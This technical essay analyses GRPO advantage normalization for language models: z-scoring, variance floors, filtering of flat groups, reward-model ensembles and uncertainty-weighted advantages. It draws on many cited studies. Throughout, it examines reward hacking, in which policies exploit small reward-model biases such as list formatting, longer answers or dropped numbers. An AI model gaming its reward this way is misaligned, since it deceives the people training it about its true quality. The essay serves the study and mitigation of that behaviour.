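Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the spread gives each prompt a suitable step size. In gradient ascent, a step is safe if the slope doesn't change much along it, so the step should be shorter when the curvature, which is how fast the slope can change, is higher.

A policy with one parameter, θ, shows how σ relates to the safe step size. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is also the reward's variance, σ², and the slope changes at a rate of at most p(1 − p). When the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, the variance is small and the expected reward is nearly flat in θ, so a longer step is safe.

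With mean subtraction alone, the step in θ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy answers the question correctly. Dividing by σ = √(p(1 − p)) makes the step proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead. This increases it from 0.25 to 0.5 when p = 0.5, and from about 0.01 to 0.1 when p = 0.01. The division therefore helps most on hard questions, where progress would otherwise be very slow.

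Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy with many parameters. The curvature near the current policy is at most a constant times σ, which makes 1/σ the natural step size. From this they derive a bound on how quickly training converges. Dividing by σ multiplies the bound by a factor of 5/2 times the average σ over prompts and training steps, so the bound is tighter whenever that average is below 0.4. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ can't exceed 0.5. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor ended at 0.47, which corresponds to an average σ of about 0.19. A tighter bound does not prove that training is faster in any particular case.

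In one set of experiments, σ and a measure of curvature were correlated within a training step (ρ = 0.41). A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics faster with per-prompt division than with batch scaling or mean subtraction alone. After 300 steps, per-prompt division led mean subtraction by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same order in a single run on a harder training set. When that model trained on questions it could mostly solve already, the final differences between the three methods were within the variation between random seeds.

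The proof assumes a checker that never errs, one correct answer per question, exact gradients and a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters up to a normalizing constant. To treat each question separately, it also assumes that the gradients of different questions are orthogonal, and in the experiments this became less true as training went on. Three of these assumptions matter for flat groups under a learned reward model:

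- **An errorless reward.** With a checker, a small σ means that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With a learned reward model, eight quite different answers can also have a small σ because the model scores them alike. In the r = f + e model, σ then mostly reflects the spread of the errors e and says little about the curvature of true quality.
- **Exact gradients.** A long step across a flat surface is safe if its direction is right. For a group of eight with small true differences, the earlier bound put the update's signal-to-noise ratio at no more than 0.57, so most of the extra distance is in a random direction.
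- **One correct answer.** In the simplified example, the step √(p(1 − p)) still shrinks to zero as σ does. On an open-ended prompt with many good answers it need not.

For example, with the bulleted lists from the previous section, the expected score's slope and curvature are both proportional to the list bonus b, and so is σ, so the step stays at about one half even if b is tiny. This long step is safe with respect to the reward model's score. The curvature argument therefore supports reaching the maximum of that score sooner, including the part of the score that consists of errors. Ge and colleagues restrict their analysis to verified rewards and leave preference training for later work.

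### Flat batches, reward units and Adam

Batch scaling limits noise amplification in a narrow group only if other groups in the batch are spread out. In a batch of 31 narrow CLIPScore groups and one wide one, the best image in each narrow group gets an advantage of 0.66, up from 0.19 in the batch of two groups, and the best in the wide group gets 6.6. If all 32 groups are narrow, the batch's standard deviation is 0.001118 and the top advantage is 1.342, the same as under per-prompt z-scoring. This limitation matters most late in training, when the policy's responses have become similar on nearly every prompt.

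Mean subtraction avoids that problem because it has no divisor, but the optimizer may reintroduce it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by 100 therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged. Ge and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and list this insensitivity to scale among the reasons per-prompt and batch scaling can give the same result.

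Adam can't restore a flat group's weight relative to the others in its batch, because it receives only the combined gradient. It gradually compensates when all the gradients shrink. Its running average of squared gradients usually gives the newest one a weight of 0.001, so the average changes slowly. If every gradient fell to a tenth of its former size at once, the updates would also fall to about a tenth and would take about 3,500 steps to climb back to half their original size. The DARLING runs on chatbot prompts lasted about 3,100 steps in total. Adam would therefore hardly inflate the update from one flat batch, while batch scaling does so immediately. Over a long run, though, Adam would undo much of the reduction in update size.

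Adam also weakens the objection to DARLING's unmatched learning rate, since it mostly cancels a constant change in the size of the advantages. It doesn't resolve the mismatch in the KL penalty, because it rescales the sum of the reward term and the penalty, which leaves their ratio the same.

That ratio depends on the reward's units, so multiplying the reward model's scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the list example with mean subtraction and b = 0.001, the policy wrote lists 50.5% of the time with DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04. With the β of 0.001 from the DARLING runs, it writes them 71% of the time, or over 99.9% if b is 0.01. Without the division, the policy exploits a small bias more slowly, but it will still exploit it fully if the penalty is weak in the reward's units and the run continues long enough.

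Batch scaling removes the dependence on units, since multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies the batch's standard deviation by ten. But it also makes the penalty's strength depend on the batch. In reward units the coefficient is β times the batch's standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the responses' scores become more similar. If a batch mixes reward models with different units, the model with the largest numbers dominates whether the scores are scaled by the batch or not divided at all.

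A trainer could avoid most of these difficulties by measuring the typical spread of rewards within a group once, before training, and dividing by that constant. This would remove the units without inflating small differences in batches whose rewards become nearly equal later in training. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried one fixed scale in part of their study. With it, averaging the reward over more people raised recall by 1.38 points, compared with 1.4 points under batch scaling. They did not test a fixed scale on a learned reward model.

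## Floors on the standard deviation and filters for flat groups

Batch scaling weakens flat groups only relative to the other groups in the batch. A floor s on the standard deviation limits how small the divisor can get. Groups with a standard deviation well above s keep roughly their ordinary z-scores, while flat groups get smaller advantages than z-scoring would give them. A filter leaves flat groups out of the update.

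### Three floors and a cutoff

There are three common ways to build the floor into the divisor:

- added constant: σ + s
- hard floor: max(σ, s)
- smooth floor: √(σ² + s²)

A cutoff, the simplest filter, keeps σ as the divisor but skips every group whose σ is below s. The table shows the results of applying all four to the two CLIPScore groups with s = 0.005. The last column gives the share of the z-scored advantage that remains when σ equals s.

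| Version | Top advantage, wide group | Top advantage, narrow group | Share left at σ = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-scoring | 1.342 | 1.342 | 100% |
| Added constant | 0.927 | 0.245 | 50% |
| Hard floor | 1.342 | 0.300 | 100% |
| Smooth floor | 1.225 | 0.293 | 71% |
| Cutoff | 1.342 | no update | 100% |

When a group's standard deviation σ is above s, the hard floor gives ordinary z-scoring. Below s, it subtracts the mean and divides by s, so the squared advantages add up to Gσ²/s² instead of G, which is 0.2 instead of 4 for the narrow group. The added constant has the same form as GRPO's ε but is large enough to matter, and it also reduces the wide group's advantages by 31%. The cutoff gives full weight to a group with a spread of 0.0051 and none to a group with a spread of 0.0049. A spread estimated from eight responses is typically off by a quarter, so which groups near the threshold count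 is a matter of chance.

### Choosing s

The floor s should be larger than τ, the standard deviation of the reward model's errors, because errors alone give a group a σ of about τ. In the earlier example with τ = 0.005, the noisy group's σ was typically 0.0051, so a hard floor of 0.005 would not change its advantages. A floor of 0.01 would roughly halve them without changing those of the other group, which had σ = 0.0112.

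A higher cutoff drops more pure-noise groups but also more groups with real differences. If a group of eight contains only normally distributed noise, 8σ²/τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, so a cutoff at σ = 1.33τ drops 95% of such groups. If the true differences are also normally distributed, the same cutoff drops about 10% of groups whose true standard deviation is 2τ and 57% of those whose true standard deviation is τ.

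Both calculations need an estimate of τ. One source is the spread of scores across rewrites that keep a response's meaning, as in Zheng and colleagues' study of travel plans. One value may not fit every prompt. In that study, the standard deviation across rewrites without a rubric was nearly twice as large on plans for eight people as on plans for two. This estimate leaves out any error that depends on a response's content, because every rewrite shares it. Disagreement between several reward models can reveal some of those errors.

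*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests a threshold for each response instead of each group. It estimates how far the reward model's weights w would have to move before an advantage changed sign, using the approximation |A| / ‖∇A‖, where ∇A is the gradient of the advantage with respect to w. A small value means a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. Dividing by σ never changes an advantage's sign, so the exact distance is the same with or without z-scoring.

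A trainer can also avoid estimating τ by setting s to a running quantile of recent spreads, such as the tenth percentile. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), a paper on vision models that choose between options, uses a similar running estimate as the divisor itself. Each new question's spread gets a weight of 1%, so a spread's influence halves after about 69 questions. On one of the paper's models, the difference in results from GRPO's per-question divisor was within the variation between random seeds. The paper's rewards measured how well answers matched a known target, so the result is little evidence about reward-model noise.

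Like ε, a fixed s stops working when the units of the reward change. Multiplying the CLIPScores by 100 means a hard floor of 0.005 no longer affects either group, while dividing them by 100 reduces even the wide group's top advantage to 0.03. In practice, switching from HPSv2 to UnifiedReward makes typical scores about eleven times larger, and retraining a reward model on new comparisons can change its scale without changing its ranking of responses.

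Setting the floor to a fraction of the typical spread in the batch makes it adjust to the reward model's scale. But this relative floor, like one set from a running quantile, falls when every group becomes flat, which is when it is needed most. Measuring τ again whenever the reward model changes keeps the floor on the right scale without letting it fall as groups flatten.

### The precedent in genomics

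Statisticians met the same inflated ratios around 2000 in microarray data. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, often with only a few samples per condition. For each gene, the usual test divides the difference between two conditions by its standard error. Some genes have a tiny standard error by chance, so they rank at the top even when their differences are trivial.

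Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, added a constant to the denominator:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s_g + s₀)

Here s_g is the standard error for gene g. They chose s₀ so that d varied about equally among genes with small and large standard errors. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression in Microarray Experiments*, instead pulled each gene's variance towards a value typical of all genes:

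s̃² = (d₀s₀² + d·s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, with d degrees of freedom, and s₀² is the typical variance, which is treated as having d₀ degrees of freedom. Smyth estimated s₀² and d₀ from all the genes together. Dividing by the adjusted standard error gives the "moderated t-statistic".

A batch of prompts, like a set of genes, provides many spreads from which to estimate a typical one. For a group of G responses, d is G − 1. With the illustrative values s₀ = 0.005 and d₀ = 3, the top advantages in the two CLIPScore groups are 1.53 and 0.41. Without the adjustment, both are 1.16 when the variance is computed with a divisor of G − 1. Unlike a floor, the adjustment also reduces unusually large spreads, which raises the advantages of the widest groups.

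A gene's standard error estimates measurement error from repeated samples and may be too small because the samples are few, whereas a group's σ measures a spread of scores that mixes real differences with errors. With 64 responses per prompt and d₀ = 3, Smyth's formula gives the group's own variance 95% of the weight, so a narrow group would again get nearly full-sized advantages. This weighting is right in genomics, where more samples make a small standard error trustworthy, but in GRPO, measuring a small σ precisely doesn't show that the scores behind it are accurate.

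Tusher and colleagues' method of choosing the constant doesn't transfer either. Z-scores already vary equally in every group, so there would be nothing to correct and their rule would return a constant near zero. The form of the denominator does carry over, with τ from rewrites replacing the standard error.

### A critic trained to keep its scores apart

Another approach is to stop the reward model from producing flat groups. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* does this for a student model that imitates a stronger teacher using only the teacher's text. A critic network learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its scores for eight student answers become the rewards for GRPO. The baseline method, GAD, trains the critic with a Bradley–Terry loss. This loss is convex in the student scores, so for a given average score it is lowest when all eight are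 equal, and it does not encourage the critic to tell the student's answers apart.

The paper measured how often this produced flat groups over a run of 192,000 groups. It called a group collapsed if its spread was below 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at that step. The share of collapsed groups was about 8.5% early, midway and late in training. With a smaller student, sampling twice as many responses per prompt lowered the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

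The remedy has two parts. The first adds a term to the critic's loss that compares the sorted scores in each group with evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution. For a group of eight, the term is at least (σ − 0.92)², so a collapsed group always adds to the loss. In the run that measured collapse, the share of collapsed groups fell below 2%, and the remaining ones all contained eight identical responses.

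The second part changes the rewards before GRPO uses them. It z-scores the critic's scores, raises the size of each z-score to the power 1.5 while keeping its sign, and z-scores the result again. This doesn't protect flat groups. The two CLIPScore groups have identical z-scores, so both get advantages of ±1.39 and ±0.27. The power transform in Sun and colleagues' SLAS acts on raw deviations, so it does shrink flat groups.

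The table lists an AI judge's scores for students with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters after one or two rounds of training against the critic. A score of 50 means the student's answers match the judge's own reference answers.

| Training | 3B, one round | 3B, two rounds | 1.5B, one round | 1.5B, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Critic term only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
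| Power transform only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

Preventing flat groups on its own helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth. Controlling only the variance of the critic's scores, rather than the full shape of their distribution, gave the 1.5-billion-parameter student 46.83, against 47.36 for the full method. Replacing the power transform with a rank-based one gave 46.69.

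The baseline also lengthened the larger student's answers from 339 tokens to 438, while the full method kept them at 328, close to the teacher's 329. The full method therefore prevented longer answers, a familiar symptom of reward hacking, though the paper doesn't report which part of the method was responsible.

The ablation results look noisier than the paper suggests. With the critic term in place, raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.2 improved the larger student's score from 47.52 to 50.20, and raising it further, up to 1.6, changed almost nothing. But an exponent of 1.2 raises the top advantage in the CLIPScore groups only from 1.342 to 1.366, so variation between training runs may explain part of the 2.7-point gain. The paper's repeated evaluations don't measure that variation, because they reran the judge on the same answers instead of training new students.

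Unlike an ordinary reward model, the critic learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's rather than good answers from bad, and it keeps learning throughout training. A trainer using a frozen reward model would have to retrain it to apply the same idea.

### Leaving flat groups out

Sun and colleagues list filtering out prompts with low reward variance as one remedy for inflated advantages, but they changed the divisor instead. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, has the most extensive experiments on filtering. At each step, its filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the most variable ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. Its rewards came from puzzles, games and mathematics problems rather than from a preference model.

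The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits the division by σ, and PPO does not divide by a per-prompt spread either.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

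The filter helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, as expected if it undoes the inflation from z-scoring. But it helped PPO more than either, and if undoing the inflation were its main effect, it should have helped GRPO most. Wang and colleagues give another explanation, which is that the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output have the same weight on every prompt, so they dominate the update where the rewards barely differ. Their filter removes both terms along with the flat group.

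A separate experiment supports the link between variance and usefulness. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Wang and colleagues trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. The models trained on the two high-variance quarters had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two low-variance quarters and 12.9% for training on all prompts.

But variance can come from noise as well as signal. When Wang and colleagues made the moves in FrozenLake, a navigation game, increasingly random, the filter's advantage held up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80% and above. Reward-model errors would distort a variance filter in the same way. The filter also needs prompts that differ in variance. On Sokoban, where the standard deviation of the prompts' variances exceeded their mean, the filter improved performance by 3 to 5 points. In one FrozenLake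 run, where the standard deviation was only 0.33 times the mean, it lowered performance by 5 points.

With right-or-wrong rewards, low variance within a group means the prompt is too easy or too hard for the policy. *VCRL* (2025) uses group variance to choose training prompts for this reason, and *Manifold Bandits* (2026) adds that choosing high-variance prompts then amounts to choosing those the policy solves about half the time. With learned scores, low variance doesn't show how hard the prompt is, because the scores of eight mediocre answers can be as close together as those of eight excellent ones.

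Filtering is also less useful when rewards tie exactly, because z-scoring already gives every response in a tied group an advantage of zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues filtered out tied groups when training their film recommender, which raised recall by about 0.2 points for both the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models but tripled the time per step.

Few filters are applied to scores from learned reward models. *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) filters prompts by the standard deviation of their reward-model scores. Its rule removes prompts whose scores vary more than a threshold, but the reasons it gives are about scores that vary too little, so it is unclear which prompts it drops.

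A softer option is to give flat prompts fewer samples. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes SuperFlow, which adjusts each group's size to the prompt's recent reward variance. A group's squared z-scores add up to its size, G, so halving the size of a flat group halves that sum.

Other methods try to widen the spread of scores by choosing different responses. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that image scores cluster near the group mean, so it generates extra images and keeps those with the most extreme scores. This helps only modestly in a noisy group. If scores and true utility have a correlation of 0.20, doubling the score variance this way raises the correlation to about 0.28. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues sample responses at several temperatures, which may produce answers that differ in actual quality.

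### What a floor changes and what it costs

There seems to be no published experiment that isolates a variance floor under a reward model trained on human preferences, but arithmetic gives some idea of what to expect. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates bulleted lists by b = 0.001. A hard floor of 0.005 cuts the first update to about a tenth of its z-scored size. But dividing by 0.005 still multiplies the bias by 200, and with DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 the policy ends up writing lists 98.8% of the time. A floor of 0.05 would hold that to 61%. To stop a small bias rather than just slow it down, the floor s has to be large compared with b/β.

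Like any other change of divisor, a floor leaves the share of noise within a group unchanged and only reduces the group's influence relative to others. This is harmful when small score differences reflect real differences in quality. The narrow CLIPScore group has a small σ, so the reward model's errors on that prompt may be small too. If τ were 0.0003 for that prompt, the correlation between scores and true utility would be about 0.96, but a hard floor of 0.005 would still cut the top advantage from 1.342 to 0.30. The same could happen to near-identical answers that differ in one important detail. Varying s with each prompt's τ would avoid this, but it would require scoring rewrites for every prompt.

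A floor also shifts the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Under z-scoring, the penalty's coefficient in units of reward shrinks towards zero as a group flattens, while a hard floor keeps it at βs or more. This restrains the policy on prompts where the reward model barely distinguishes the responses, but it can also undo earlier progress on those prompts. *Plan-R1* describes the extreme case, in which removing σ without adjusting β lets the penalty suppress improvement. It replaces σ with a constant no greater than 1 and reports stable performance over a wide range of values. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their scale is known in advance, whereas a trainer using a learned reward model has to measure the scale.

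## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty weights

Changing the divisor doesn't change the share of noise within a group, so lowering that share requires better scores. One way to get them is to train several reward models and average their scores, which cancels some of their errors. A trainer can also estimate each score's uncertainty, for example from how much the models disagree, and give uncertain responses less weight.

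### What averaging removes

Suppose M reward models score the same responses, and each model's error has variance τ² within a group. The models have a fraction c of that variance in common, and the rest is independent. The error of the average score then has variance

τ²(c + (1 − c)/M)

Averaging divides the independent part by M and leaves the shared part unchanged. The table shows the result for the two groups from the earlier example, with τ = 0.005.

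| Reward models | Error variance (millionths) | Correlation with true utility, true standard deviation 0.01 | Correlation with true utility, true standard deviation 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Five, half the variance shared | 15 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited, half the variance shared | 12.5 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Five, nothing shared | 5 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

If the models share half their error variance, using five raises the correlation in the flat group only from 0.20 to 0.25, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.27. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same formula as an effective number of independent judges, M/(1 + (M − 1)c), which is 1.67 for five models that share half their error variance. In a test with four learned judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5.

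Averaging the scores reduces the flat group's typical spread from 0.0051 to 0.004, but z-scoring divides by this smaller spread, so the squared advantages still total eight. Noise makes up 94% of that total, compared with 96% for a single model.

### Averaging before or after z-scoring

The result is different if the program z-scores each model's scores first and then averages the z-scores. Suppose two models score four responses, and their z-scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and 0.45, −1.34, 1.34, −0.45. The averages are −0.45, −0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. Their squares add up to 2 instead of 4 because the two models' scores are uncorrelated and partly cancel.

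For M models whose scores have an average correlation κ within the group, the typical size of the averaged advantage is

√((1 + (M − 1)κ)/M)

If the models agree perfectly, the size stays at 1. For five models with unrelated scores, it is about 0.45. In the example, when the models' errors share nothing, the size is 0.92 in the group with large true differences and 0.48 in the flat group, so disagreement shrinks the group that deserves less weight. When half the error variance is shared, the sizes are 0.96 and 0.78, and the flat group keeps most of its influence because the models agree about much of their error.

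Normalizing the averages again within the group would undo the shrinkage, but normalizing over the whole batch keeps it. *GDPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards at once, z-scores each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalizes the sums over the batch. In a batch with one group of each kind and half the error variance shared, normalizing over the batch would reduce the flat group's share of the squared advantages to 40%, from 50% under ordinary z-scoring. Averaging the raw scores and subtracting the mean would reduce it to 12%.

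GDPO normalizes each reward separately to preserve the differences between combinations of rewards, which GRPO can lose when it normalizes their sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses the method to keep one reward from dominating the others. In its image-generation experiments, a Bradley–Terry preference score and a checklist of right-or-wrong items varied on very different scales, so the more variable one would dominate the group's σ if the two were simply added. With GDPO, training FLUX.1-dev on both rewards improved both, whereas training on either one alone made the other worse. But z-scoring each reward separately discards the information that a reward model barely distinguished the responses. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum. In an ensemble, this helps when the correlation comes from real quality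 and hurts when it comes from a shared bias. For example, if five models all overrate bulleted lists by a trivial amount, and two responses differ only in that one uses a list, every model's z-scores are +1 and −1, and averaging them gives the same values.

A trainer can avoid this by measuring each model's typical scale once, dividing its scores by that constant, and then averaging the results. Afrin and Shihab put their judges on a common scale this way, using data separate from the test data.

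Preference data leave each reward model's average score on a prompt undetermined, so one model may score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others. If the program averages the models' scores, subtracting the group mean removes this offset. But if it takes the lowest score for each response, that one model will decide every comparison. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Within a GRPO group, subtracting each model's own group mean before combining the scores would serve the same purpose.

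### The 2023 experiments

Two papers from 2023 showed the benefits and limits of using ensembles against overoptimization. Both used best-of-n sampling and PPO, so neither tested how ensembles interact with per-prompt z-scoring.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues' design. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five small reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

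- the mean
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a constant times the variance among the five

With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles ended about 30% above the average single model on clean labels and about 75% above it on noisy ones. No overoptimization occurred with the lowest score or the variance penalty. It did occur with the plain mean on noisy labels, since one model that greatly overrates a response can pull the mean up.

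Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 on noisy labels, and the policy's final quality suffered. During training on noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. An ensemble of four models did nearly as well as one of five.

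Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the same source, models of the same size had nearly equal accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, and their agreement fell further as a policy trained against one of them.

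The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. They used 3-billion-parameter models to choose summaries by best-of-n sampling, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ones from the starting policy. The larger model scored the chosen summary higher in 90% of cases when the ensemble's models differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. Models that share their pretraining share more of their errors, so averaging them helps less, as the formula for the average would predict.

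Some forms of reward hacking survived even the more diverse ensembles. When the policy trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the human-preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones. In summarization, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the source doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. The ensemble and its individual members drifted in the same direction each time. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but can be unanimously wrong far from the training data, where reinforcement learning tends to take the policy.

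### Errors on which the models agree

Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If a feature raises all the scores by the same amount, the scores are equally consistent with the feature making responses better and with every model overrating it. Disagreement among the models measures only the part of the error that averaging can reduce.

This makes disagreement less reliable for estimating τ, whether for a variance floor or for a weight. In the flat group, with five models and half the error variance shared, disagreement would reveal an error variance of only 2.5 millionths in the averaged score. The trainer would then attribute the other 13.5 of the 16 millionths of score variance to real differences and infer a correlation with true utility of 0.92, when the actual correlation is 0.25.

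Detecting the error that ensemble members share requires an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that two such measures suffice if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. That condition is hard to meet for open-ended prompts. Two judges they considered for this role, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

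Their own comparison of ensemble rules used 120 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges chose among them. The plain mean of the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the best single judge did so for 7.5%. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting by covariance each reached 10.8%. None of the rules differed reliably from the plain mean. The five-judge mean picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and its selected answers' scores overstated their quality less. But only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could reveal little difference between the methods.

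*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the quality of uncertainty estimates from ensembles of small output networks on one frozen language model, ensembles of lightweight adapters that modify all of its layers, random dropout of the network's units, and a Bayesian treatment of the final layer. The score rewards confident correct predictions about preference pairs and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best across datasets and model sizes. The starting model mattered more, and methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains from larger models tapered off, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper does not train policies with these estimates.

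Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did train policies, using a version of PPO whose KL penalty grows with uncertainty. For a response with reward r and estimated error variance v, the objective is

r − v · log(π/π₀)

where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the policy in training and the reference policy. Ordinary PPO in their comparison uses 1 in place of v. The penalty allows large changes where the reward is reliable and resists them where it is not.

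The experiments compared 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each of seven pairings of a language model with a reward source. One pairing used GPT-2 and ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each, and took v to be the variance among their scores. The others used AI judges that gave each text a range of plausible scores. The average quality of the two kinds of policy was statistically indistinguishable in all seven pairings, but the variance between runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower for the variance-aware policies. With GPT-2, 29% of the ordinary policies ended up worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The advantage shrank when the uncertainty was similar for all responses.

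Some of this steadiness may come from a stronger penalty overall. When a judge's range is 20 points wide, v is 33, compared with 1 in ordinary PPO. A policy that moves less has less room to go wrong. In the six pairings with AI judges, the "true" reward was the midpoint of the judge's own range, so a bias in the judge would have gone unnoticed.

The objective is also sensitive to constant shifts in reward, which is a problem for preference-trained rewards because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on reward differences. Banerjee and colleagues show that the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(βv)), where β is a constant, so adding five points to every response's reward would favor responses with small v. Subtracting the group mean first would prevent this.

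### A reward model that predicts its own error

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty estimate in GRPO's advantage without an ensemble. Its reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the ratings a response might receive, and the median serves as the reward score.

A second step, conformal calibration, adjusts the width of the range. The researchers hold out 20% of the training data. For each held-out response, they find the smallest number of neighbouring gaps between quantiles for which the narrowest block of that many gaps contains the actual rating. They then choose the number that is enough for 90% of these responses, and the narrowest block with that many gaps becomes the interval for a new response. The interval contains the actual rating at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new responses resemble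 the held-out ones. A policy's responses gradually become less like them during training, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

The width of the interval gives each response an error variance vᵢ. Pan and colleagues subtract the average of these from the observed variance of the scores to estimate the variance of the true differences, S²:

S² = max(0, σ² − average of vᵢ) + a tiny constant

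The new advantage is

Ãᵢ = S²/(S² + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − m)/S

The first factor, the reliability weight, is close to 1 when the error is small and close to 0 when it is large.

If every response in a group has the same error variance, this formula reduces to the ordinary z-score times S/σ. Pan and colleagues describe that case as equivalent to standard GRPO, but this is true only within a group, because S/σ differs between groups. S/σ estimates the correlation between scores and true utility. With correct values of vᵢ, it is 0.89 in the group with large true differences and 0.20 in the flat one, so the squared advantages would typically add up to 6.4 and 0.3 instead of 8 in each. In a batch with one group of each kind, noise would make up 23% of the squared advantages, compared with 58% under z-scoring and 33% under mean subtraction alone.

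The estimates behind this weight are rough. In a group of eight whose rewards differ only by noise, σ² exceeds the true error variance by chance about a third of the time, and the group then still gets sizeable advantages. The paper's formula for converting interval width to variance makes the variance four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. This mistake would leave the flat group with almost no weight and halve the advantages in the other group. The interval covers individual ratings, so it is also wide when human raters disagree about a response whose average rating the model predicts well.

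Pan and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which one of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip gets an extreme score. The first response is short and useful and scores 8.0. The fourth is long and repetitive, full of bold text and buzzwords, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 20.0. The mean is 9.0, so z-scoring gives the bad response +1.66, close to the limit of 1.73 for a group of four, and the good one −0.15. Pan and colleagues say the bad response would have a wide interval and therefore a weight near zero.

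That would not help the good response, because the formula keeps the ordinary group mean of 9.0. Suppose the error variance is 100 for the bad response and 1 for each of the others. The bad response's advantage falls to about 0.40, but the good one's becomes −0.22, slightly worse than before. If the bad response's variance were above about 173, the estimate of S² would drop to zero, and so would all four advantages. Also weighting each score in the mean by the inverse of its variance would help more. The mean would then be 5.4, and the good response would be 2.6 points above it.

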